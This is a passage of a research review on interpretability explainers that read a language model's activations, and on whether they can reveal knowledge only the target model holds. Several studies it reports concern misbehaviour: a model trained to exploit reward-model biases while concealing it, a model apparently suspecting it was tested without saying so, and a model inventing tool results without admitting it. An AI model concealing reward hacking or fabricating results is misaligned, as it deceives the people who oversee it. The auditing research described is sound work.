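The explainers' descriptions also suggested that Opus suspected it was being tested. In ten of sixteen sets of evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that mentioned a test. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. In seven of those ten sets, Opus's output never mentioned being tested. The descriptions also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur across positions than to single claims.

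These audits revealed things the target had not said, but they don't show that the explainer lacked the knowledge. Anthropic usually starts its explainers from earlier versions of the model they will explain. An explainer that started from a version trained on the mistranslated examples could have the same fixation on Russian.

An experiment with a deliberately misaligned model bears more directly on the question. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (models that score replies during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way.

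Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a fixed list of learned features, did not reliably help. Some of the natural language autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training data contained no text about it.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the explainer from the altered model, so it had already learned about the study, as they acknowledge. They interpret the result as training that drew out what the model knew. This is a sensible way to audit one's own model, but it does not test target-only knowledge because the explainer shares that knowledge, as does an explainer trained on the target's biographies. They cover the relevant case only in a short note, where they report that the explainers seem to transfer well between fine-tuned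 versions but that nobody studied this carefully.

### The same explainer on altered models

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* fills this gap with a concealed-word experiment. The researchers took the released explainers for four open models and, without further training, applied them to twelve fine-tuned copies of those models, three for each. The copies had learned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. The explainer received a single activation each time and no question about secrets. Its description contained the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions, depending on the model.

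The table gives these rates, then the rates for the chat formatting and user messages alone, where all three copies of a model read the same text.

| Target model | Own word, all positions | Own word, same text | Another copy's word, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 12% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 22% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 14% | 0.3% |

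The last two columns show a preference for each copy's own word, which would not appear if the explainer were only recovering the text. This is the cleanest evidence so far that an explainer can report something it was never taught. At one position in a prompt that asked for the secret, the description suggested "name of the celestial body" for the "moon" copy of Gemma-3-12B and "opposite of a boat" for the "ship" copy. For the "snow" copy, it referred to snow, ice and weather vocabulary.

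Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked at how much a target can change before its explainer stops working. They used the same four explainers with twenty Taboo copies of each model. First they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. A shift of 1 means the copy's activation on a text differs from the original's by about as much as the original's activations typically vary between unrelated prompts. Then they measured how much the fraction of variance explained changed.

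| Target model | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in score, neutral prompts | Shift, Taboo prompts | Change in score, Taboo prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

For three of the models, reconstruction was at least about as good on the copies as on the original. But the activations had hardly changed on neutral prompts, so a pair that missed everything new could still reconstruct them well. Prompts about the game are more informative because the new training changes those activations most, and Llama's score fell sharply on them. The unchanged Llama explainer still named the secret at 14% of positions in the other experiment, so a poor reconstruction can still contain the fact an auditor wants.

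Qwen2.5-Coder, a relative of Qwen2.5-7B, was retrained more heavily, on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. Its activations were so different that the original explainer was of no use. All of the successes in this section so far involve copies that had changed only a little.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried removing what a copy shares with its original by running both on the same text, subtracting one activation from the other, and giving the explainer the difference. Since the explainer had only seen whole activations in training, they first checked that it could describe the result of such arithmetic, using word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the word that completed the analogy.

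When given the differences between models, the explainers recovered most of the twenty secret words from prompts unrelated to the game. Two of these successes, "book" and "song", are weak evidence because the explainers mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whichever copy they were reading.

### How readable is a narrowly trained model?

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that it applies to ordinary models, because a model trained only on hints about the moon may represent the moon whatever text it is processing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They took 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, including six Taboo models, and compared each model's activations with those of its original on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference revealed the subject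 of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they inserted its average difference into a Patchscopes prompt, the most likely continuations included "cat" and "kitty". Across the types of model they tested, between 20 and 80% of the top tokens related to the training subject. An AI agent that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only prompt the models did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts.

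Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cats, the model can lower its error by representing cats no matter what it is reading. Their evidence comes from blocking the direction of the average difference inside the fine-tuned models. The models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

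The Taboo results show signs of the same thing. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the secret word most readily at positions before the user's message. The activations there don't depend on what the user goes on to ask, so the explainer was reading something the target represents constantly. The explainer still read out knowledge that only the target had, but one constant word is much easier to find than a fact about a particular person, which the target may represent only when that person comes up.

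When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text to the training data for every ten about the planted subject, the traces became much fainter. With equal amounts, their agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject and nothing more. However, diluting the data also made some models learn the planted facts less firmly.

Karvonen and colleagues took this into account by making general chat 90% of the training data for their Taboo and gender models, and their explainer still found the Taboo word 21% of the time. This reply is good but incomplete, because Minder and colleagues tested dilution on false facts in models of one to two billion parameters, and a Taboo model might keep more of its trace.

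Another test by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that dilution does matter. They trained models to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, using data that was half ordinary chat. They then gave the explainer the difference between each model and its original, and an AI agent used the explainer's answers to work out what the training had been. The average grade was 2 out of 5, the same as with Minder and colleagues' method.

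Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar audit on earlier models trained on the same kinds of bad advice. Minder and colleagues' method averaged 3.55, an Activation Oracle 3.18 and a natural language autoencoder 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent with no access to activations. The gap between 2 and 3.18 would fit with narrow training having made the earlier models easier to read, but it is only suggestive because the two audits used different models.

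The biographies are a better answer to the objection. A constant trace could reveal that a target had learned about people and their favourite foods, but not which of a hundred people likes which food. To score above the guessing rate, the explainer needs information specific to the name the target has just read. So although the 14% score on PersonaQA looks low, it is in one respect stronger evidence than the secret words. It is also a more realistic estimate of how much an explainer recovers when the target isn't representing the answer all the time.

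### Vague answers and invented details

Even if explainers can report knowledge that only the target model has, an auditor needs to know when they do. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues tried the released explainers on new problems and found many of the answers too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the explainers confidently made them up.

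They set three tasks where recovering the text could not help, and the explainers performed at or near chance on all of them. The first was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written any of it, and the explainer gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. The second was to tell whether a user's stated preference had swayed the target's reasoning when the reasoning never mentioned the user. The third was to identify what was confusing the target about a puzzle that lacked a piece of information.

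The explainers did better at identifying why a target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, their correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the nearby text.

These failures do not contradict the secret-word results, because in these tests the target knew nothing that the explainer did not. Most of the tasks concern what a model is doing at a given moment. The work on topics censored in China does concern facts, but the explainer already had them and could give them without reading any activations. Jakkli and colleagues want every evaluation to include tasks on which text inversion cannot help and a run in which the explainer gets no activations, and this advice applies to both kinds of test.

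Karvonen and colleagues had warned of similar problems with Activation Oracles. They note that the explainers often guess, since nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty. Anthropic describes a subtler error. If a target has noticed several things about an Irish user but has not concluded that the user is Irish, an explainer might draw that correct conclusion itself and wrongly present it as the target's.

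Bauer and colleagues tried to fix the vagueness and invention by changing the training in four ways. They replaced LatentQA's questions with new ones about the target's own reasoning. Another language model split a piece of reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's words but might be answerable from the first part's activations. Bauer and colleagues also used the target's own writing instead of web pages for the word-prediction task, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors.

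On Bauer and colleagues' own tests, where chance performance is zero, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing LatentQA made the largest difference, raising the score to 0.310 on its own. The score for giving concrete answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The explainer invented more details at first, apparently because the new questions had trained it to make more specific claims, which can be wrong. As the researchers added the other changes, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They call the gains in capability marginal and say that the explainers still invent things frequently.

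They also found that some of the earlier failures came from how people had used the explainers. The near-chance result on swayed reasoning, described above, came largely from a bias towards answering "No". On a backtracking task, the original explainer averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last fifty. The higher score beat that of a model of the same size that could read the whole text, although this comparison does not rule out that nearby text helped the explainer.

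For single facts, they suggest asking the same question several times. On the Taboo task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. They drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. That left 19.4% of the cases, but the answers to those were right 94.3% of the time. This could be very useful to an auditor who can leave most questions unanswered.

Agreement across the explainer's answers is informative on Taboo because the explainer has no default word that is right for every target. It would be much less informative for a stereotyped fact, because an explainer that defaults to saying people like pizza will say so every time, whatever the target.

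None of these four changes trains the explainer on targets that have knowledge it lacks. To do this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training a natural language autoencoder on differences between Taboo copies and their originals, giving the explainer a bonus whenever its description contained the copy's secret word. They used six words for training and ran the final test on seven others, for which the explainer had never received a bonus.

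For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right test word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%. The explainer had therefore become better at reading unfamiliar secrets, not just at listing likely ones, after practice with only six. The same training helped Gemma-3-12B much less, raising its share from 5.9% to 10.0%. Most of that gain came from words its explainer had already named occasionally, and it still failed to name the words it had almost never found before.

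## The view that an explainer must resemble the model it explains

Almost every explainer described so far began as a copy of its target, or of the model researchers had made the target from. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this resemblance is part of why explainers work. (This is not the Li group that built PersonaQA.) Their privileged access hypothesis holds that a model trained to explain its own computations explains them more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

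If the hypothesis is right, it creates a problem for explaining target-only knowledge. The model best able to explain a target's activations would be the one most like the target, but the more alike the two models are, the less knowledge the target has that the explainer lacks.

### Three tests of self-explanation

In these experiments, a copy of the target model learns to describe the original, which stays fixed, so the phrase "explaining itself" is slightly loose. Li, Guo and colleagues set three tasks whose answers they could find by experimenting on the target.

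The first is to describe a feature, which is a direction in the target's activations that a sparse autoencoder has learned. The explainer receives this direction as a vector and describes the kind of text that activates it. To find the right description, researchers record how strongly the feature responds to each token in many texts. A second language model, the simulator, uses each candidate description to predict those responses, and the best description is the one that yields the predictions most closely correlated with the real responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers took existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database.

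Activation patching tests how the target responds to a change in its internal state. The researchers ran the target on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. They then replaced its activations at one token, across about a quarter of its layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The target either still answered "France" or switched to another answer, such as "Italy". The explainer receives the original text and the inserted vector, and has to predict the result.

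For input ablation, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and ran the target with and without it. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. It read the question and hint as ordinary text and received no activations.

The table shows the feature results for a Llama-3.1-8B target. In the first column, a language model rated how closely each description matched the reference. The last two columns cover full activations and differences between the activations for two similar sentences, which were both new to the explainers because they trained only on features. These inputs have no reference descriptions, so the scores are the simulator's correlation multiplied by 100.

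| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, input map aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
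| Untrained copy of the target (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On full activations, Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than an untrained copy of the target, although that copy got five attempts at different strengths. They also did worse than reusing the description of the most similar training feature. The target also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71 to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24 to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower.

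### Self-knowledge or a shared coordinate system

The target's advantage could have a simpler cause than self-knowledge. Suppose one model represents cities as (1, 0) and foods as (0, 1), and another does the reverse. They make the same distinction, but the second model's layers would treat the first model's vector for a city as a food. An explainer of the first model would therefore have to learn to swap the numbers if it were built from the second model, but not if it were built from the first.

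Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model has an advantage in explaining itself only because it already works in its own representational space, while any other model needs an extra step of alignment. They consider this advantage a consequence of the architecture rather than evidence of introspection.

Much of the feature data supports this view. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target but has the same architecture and similar training, and it scored within half a point of the target on full activations. Its activations were 97% similar to the target's. The similarity was 85% for the Instruct version, 21% for the aligned 70B model and 0.1% for Qwen, and their scores on full activations fell in the same order.

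The 70B model gives the most direct evidence. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so it needs an adapter, a trained map that converts the target's vectors into inputs it can use. In one version, the adapter started out random and trained along with the explainer. In the other, the researchers first trained the adapter to turn the target's activation for a text into the 70B model's activation for the same text. This first step used no explanations, yet it raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8, closing 57% of the gap to the target. The researchers did not report results for Qwen with this step, so it is unclear how much of its deficit also came from poorly translated activations.

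A test with Gemma-2-9B as the target contradicts the hypothesis as stated. Gemma scored 43.5 at describing its own features, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on the same features and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. The best explainer was therefore a closely related model rather than the target.

The other two tasks are harder to explain by coordinates alone. The table below shows how often each explainer got the whole answer right. The last column is for explainers that were trained on activation patching without receiving the inserted vector.

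| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | By itself, without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 59.9% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | no vector in this task |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | no vector in this task |

Each model explained itself better than the other model did, so the results do not just reflect one model being the better explainer overall. In activation patching, a copy of the target that was not given the vector still outperformed the other model that was. Qwen also led by 25 points on input ablation, which uses no vector, so that lead cannot come from the other model misreading a foreign vector.

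Self-simulation would explain this. A copy of the target can work out how it would answer without the hint, then report that answer. Singh and colleagues point out that this gives a model an advantage over outsiders without requiring it to represent its own states. Success of this kind doesn't show that an explainer can describe knowledge only the target has, because the explainer is using what it shares with the target.

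Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found signs that explanations come to depend on the explainer's own behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers, using explanations that were true of the model before this training. They penalized it for changing its answers, but the answers still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behavior 79% of the time, although it had never trained on those explanations.

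They then copied activations between pairs of questions. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behavior better than the new.

This coupling is useful when a model describes itself. An explainer that worked this way on a separate model would describe its own behavior instead, and would be wrong wherever the two models differed. The PersonaQA explainers made a similar mistake when they reported the countries they would have guessed themselves.

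Text-only tests of whether models predict themselves best have given mixed results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations from other model families, even when the other models were stronger. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on data about each other, and each model was predicted as well by the other as by itself.

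*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that a Qwen explainer could predict Llama better than Llama could predict itself, and that general ability mattered at least as much as being the same model. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

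Probes avoid the coordinate problem because a probe trains directly on the activations it will read, whichever model they come from. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes in *Masked by Consensus* to test whether a model's activations contain information about its own mistakes that another model's activations lack.

They gave the same questions to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each target model, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the other models' activations, all taken at the end of the question. Each probe predicted whether the target would answer correctly. Three of the datasets test factual recall and two test mathematics.

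On the full datasets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations predicted its factual mistakes slightly better than the other models' activations did, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' mistakes. This suggests that Gemma's activations are more informative in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Llama would answer a factual question correctly would therefore also be right about Gemma about 80% of the time, without using any information about Gemma.

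They therefore tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of whatever the other model's activations indicated.

For these questions, each of the three models' own activations had a statistically significant advantage on all three factual datasets. The table shows the AUC of the target's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. It comes from a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B.

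| Target | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The advantage was significant for every model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. There was no advantage in mathematics. On the second mathematical dataset, GSM1K, other models' activations were often better predictors, though the three smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

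The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared around layers 10 to 15 and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues think this advantage reflects the target's attempt to retrieve a fact from memory. Models store different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend mostly on the problem.

The effect is small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for its own activations and 0.50, which is chance, for the best alternative. The test is also biased against the other models. On these questions, anything in Llama's activations that predicts Llama's success predicts Gemma's failure, so a probe that learned to use it will do badly.

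Ashuach and colleagues respond to a different objection, that these questions are harder, by arguing that difficulty should have lowered every probe's performance equally. That doesn't address the tilt, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to the gap on ordinary questions. But the main finding still holds, because the tilt can only exist if activations carry information about what their own model knows.

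This result makes it more plausible that an explainer could find facts in the target's activations that only the target knows. It also suggests that those activations contain some information that another model cannot get from reading the same question. However, the probes predicted only whether the target would answer correctly, which is much less than naming the fact it had retrieved.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, kept the model the same and varied the activations. They gave a target model a story about a personal dispute and a hint about who was in the wrong. They trained small add-ons to the target, called monitors, to predict whether the hint had changed its answer. Some monitors read the target's internal state from the original run, while others read it from a rerun in which the researchers had reworded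 the story, changed the chat formatting or added a system prompt.

Monitors with the original state had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. Across this task and a second one about code review, their lead over the best rerun was at most 0.014. The monitors could read purely internal information, because in a separate check they detected whether the researchers had added or subtracted a random vector. But for predicting the target's behavior, rerunning the same model on much the same text worked nearly as well. The original state helped more when rewording the story changed the target's answer.

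### Explainers trained on a target's secret

In the secret-word experiment described earlier, Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an explainer on activations from the suspect model itself can backfire. An auditor might want to do this if resemblance helps. But explainers trained on a target with the same secret named the word much less often than an explainer trained on the original model. Even when close synonyms and good clues counted as correct, they succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 99% for the explainer trained on the original model.

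Bersia and Gaintseva trained four targets for each of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). Two gave hints and two refused to discuss the secret. In each pair, one target trained only on the game, and the other also trained on an equal amount of ordinary chat. Every explainer started from the original Qwen3-8B, so it could not have inherited a habit of secrecy from the target's weights. The explainers trained on the same kinds of task and differed only in which model supplied the activations.

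The researchers also trained a target with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and gave its activations to explainers that had trained on targets with only one secret. The table shows the average probability each explainer assigned to each word when the target was giving hints.

| Source of the explainer's training activations | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
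| "Leaf" target | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| "Moon" target | 0.069 | 0.143 |
| "Leaf" target with ordinary chat | 0.043 | 0.329 |
| "Moon" target with ordinary chat | 0.072 | 0.262 |

Every explainer read "moon" more easily than "leaf", so each result is best compared with the first row. Training on the "leaf" target cut the probability of "leaf" by about four-fifths and that of "moon" by a quarter. Training on the "moon" target more than halved the probability of "moon" and left that of "leaf" slightly higher. These explainers mainly became worse at reading the word that was present throughout their own training.

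The probes that still found the word inside these explainers were right about 93% of the time on hint prompts, where chance was 20%. This figure could overstate how well the probes detected the word, since their training and test examples came from the same few targets, and they may have learned to recognize the target instead.

A second experiment is more convincing. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the explainer's training in six of its 36 layers, just past the middle, the probability of "flag" rose from 0.25 to 0.73, and the other four words became 1.5 to 3 times as likely. The information must have reached the explainer, and part of its training kept it out of the answer.

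The failing explainers' confidence gave little sign of their errors. When reading hints about "leaf", the explainer trained on the "leaf" target gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. For the explainer trained on the original model, the figures were 0.80 and 0.63, so an auditor who relied on confidence would have trusted the worse explainer slightly more.

Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact mechanism. One likely explanation is that the secret left a trace in nearly all of the training activations but was rarely the right answer to a training question, so the explainer learned to discount it. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. The loss was much smaller there, and ordinary chat in the target's training had probably made the trace less constant. If this explanation is right, the danger is greatest for knowledge that a target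 represents all the time, which is also the kind that an explainer trained on the original model can read most easily. The effect may be weaker for a fact that comes up only occasionally, such as one person's favourite dish.

The study covers only single-word secrets in one eight-billion-parameter model. Every explainer did worse on targets that refused to discuss their secrets, and the differences were smaller for those targets. The study also did not test an explainer that had itself learned the secret. The PersonaQA experiments came closer to that case, and explainers trained on the biographies scored just as well when the target had no knowledge of the people. On this evidence, the safer choice for an auditor is an explainer built from a model closely related to the target and trained on activations from before the target acquired the suspected knowledge.

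## Whether the knowledge is present in the activations

An explainer can report only what the activation contains, however closely it resembles its target. A low score on planted facts may therefore mean that the activations did not contain those facts.

### How a stored fact reaches an activation

Training stores facts in a model's weights, which stay the same for every text. The model computes new activations for each text, and a stored fact appears in them only if something in the text triggers its recall.

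Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it completed with "Apple". Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The researchers blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier words in a few neighbouring layers, then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

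Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which state the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35 to 45% and had the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and the subject later.

The activation at the subject's last token comes to encode many related facts as it passes through the layers. Geva and colleagues converted this activation into a ranking of words and checked how many of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input vectors before any layer had processed them. In GPT-J, the top words for "Joe Montana" included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Most of this information came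 from the early feed-forward layers.

This is promising for explainer models because it means a name alone can bring several facts into the activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same process for athletes. Early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token and convert them into a representation of the athlete's sport, which a linear map can read.

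Other facts may not appear until they are needed to continue the text. In about 70% of the predictions that Geva and colleagues studied, attention heads (units that work in parallel within the attention part) extracted the answer, and these heads often stored the link between subject and answer in their own weights. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies a head that turns countries into capitals and produces some of the right capitals even from a country's raw input vector. With a head like this, the capital need not be present in the country's own activation, and may first appear at the position where the model is about to output it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows by construction that a small transformer can store facts this way, with the answer appearing at the relation's token once that token has attended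 to the subject.

The usual PersonaQA prompt, "My name is Maria", identifies a person but contains no question about her. If the target model retrieves ramen when it processes her name, the activations contain that information for the explainer to find. If an attention head retrieves ramen only when the text mentions food, the activation may only identify Maria, and an explainer that was not trained on her biography cannot infer ramen from that. The secret words in the Taboo experiments are easier to find, since explainers can recover most of them even from prompts unrelated to the game.

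A researcher could instead give the target the text "Maria's favourite dish is" and copy the last activation. That would probably raise the explainer's score, but the target would already be about to output the answer, so the researcher could let it finish the sentence. The method is more useful for a target that withholds the answer, though the researcher still has to know what to ask about.

### What probes and direct questions say about the ceiling

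Probes can show roughly how much of the biographies reaches the activations. Li and colleagues trained one on activations for 160 of their 200 invented people and tested it on the other 40. It correctly predicted 38% of favourite foods, 30% of drinks, 25% of sports, 20% of music genres and board games, and 18% of countries. Guessing would score at least about 10%. The LatentQA-trained explainer was within three percentage points of the probe on countries, drinks and music genres. It did worse on foods and sports and better on board games.

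The probe is tested on people it has never seen, such as Maria, so an activation that only identifies her doesn't help it. To beat guessing, it has to find a signal for ramen that looks the same for her as for other people who like ramen. The better scores therefore suggest that the target recalls some attributes when it reads a name, though perhaps weakly. If ten dishes were equally common, identifying the right one would take 3.32 bits, and by Fano's inequality an accuracy of 38% requires at least 0.40 bits of information about the dish. For ten equally common countries, an accuracy of 18% requires only 0.04 bits.

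The probe's accuracy is better evidence of the minimum that can be read from the activations than of the highest score an explainer could reach. With ten possible answers, the probe had only about 16 people per answer to learn from, and it can find only linear patterns, so a better-trained reader might extract more from the same activations. Still, the comparison shows that the explainer's low scores alone are not evidence that it missed an easily readable answer.

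Karvonen and colleagues could not train a probe on their version of PersonaQA because too few people shared each attribute. The target models' own recall is another clue to the most an explainer could read from their activations. The targets answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is near chance.

The 80% score shows that the weights hold most of the facts. An explainer could approach that score if the target recalled each fact whenever it read the person's name, but the yes-or-no result makes this doubtful. To answer "Is Maria's favourite sport hockey?", the target has to recall her sport and compare it with hockey. The comparison should be fairly easy if the target reliably recalls the sport when it reads her name. The highest score an explainer could reach using activations from "My name is Maria" is therefore probably well below 80%,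 and the open-model explainers' 14% may be less of a failure than it looks.

However, 55% is not the ceiling for yes-or-no questions either. For Llama and Qwen, the explainers answered these questions more accurately than the targets did. The activations they received came from a sentence that gave only the person's name, so the activations must have held information that the targets failed to use when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues say the highest attainable score is unclear, which seems right.

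In other cases, a probe suggests that the activations contain information the explainer fails to report. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, the explainer was near chance at telling whether a user's views had swayed the target's reasoning, while a probe on the same activations reached an AUC of 0.77. The researchers scored that probe on its own training data, so the figure is probably too high. Still, Bauer and colleagues found that an explainer's preference for "Yes" over "No" carried a strong signal on a similar task, which also suggests that the information was in the activations.

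Bauer and colleagues also trained explainers further on a set of narrow tasks, and the explainers never did better than simple linear probes. So when labelled examples exist, it makes sense to train a probe before deciding that an explainer has missed something.

### Knowledge that a model cannot state

A model's activations can also contain more than the model reports when asked. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes probes that detect a model's final answer while the model is still writing its reasoning. Stopping the reasoning at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

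Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for knowledge that a model never states at all. They chose three attributes that help to predict the next word but that a chat assistant has probably not learned to report:

- the native language of someone writing an essay in English, from nine languages (849 essays)
- the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920, from three periods (996 excerpts)
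- the age of a blogger, from three age groups (901 posts)

They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B to judge each attribute, either from the text or only from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations at four to eight random positions. They tried 32 wordings of the question, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every one. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen, although it judged the bloggers' ages less well than the other two attributes.

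Opus's success shows that the text contained the clues. Qwen's activations evidently encoded some of them, for instance that a passage read like eighteenth-century prose. Qwen did not mention these when asked about the text, so it had knowledge that it could not state.

The explainer started as a copy of Qwen3-8B and the target was the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so the target had learned nothing that the explainer lacked. Maria's ramen is different, because no reader could infer it from her name. The experiment shows that an explainer can describe what ordinary questions fail to elicit, but it does not test whether an explainer can report a fact it was never taught.

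Some of the improvement may also have come from outside Qwen. Before reinforcement learning, the explainer was trained on descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the texts themselves. It may have learned from them to mention things like a writer's background or a book's period. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose sharply during the reinforcement learning that followed. Qwen also received eight descriptions of each position, which gave a faint clue several chances to appear.

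In another of their tests, Qwen had to look up records with a broken tool. They kept only the cases where it invented a result and did not admit it. Some descriptions of the activations over the invented text included phrases such as "mock license records". Descriptions of honest transcripts were judged to indicate invention only about 1% of the time. Here too, the activations contained information that Qwen left out of its answer, and again it was not a fact unfamiliar to the explainer.

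### Why a description may leave something out

Bazzani and Mossing tracked their scores over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds, but after that some kept rising while others levelled off or fell. They suggest three reasons why a description might lack useful information.

The information may be absent from the activations. The researchers suspect this for two tasks: inferring bloggers' ages and judging whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. The explainer's scores on both stayed flat despite changes to the method and training beyond the first 100 rounds. Flat scores are weak evidence of absence, though, because training might never have rewarded the explainer for mentioning the information. Opus also had trouble inferring ages, but this is only indirect evidence because Opus read the blog posts, not Qwen's activations.

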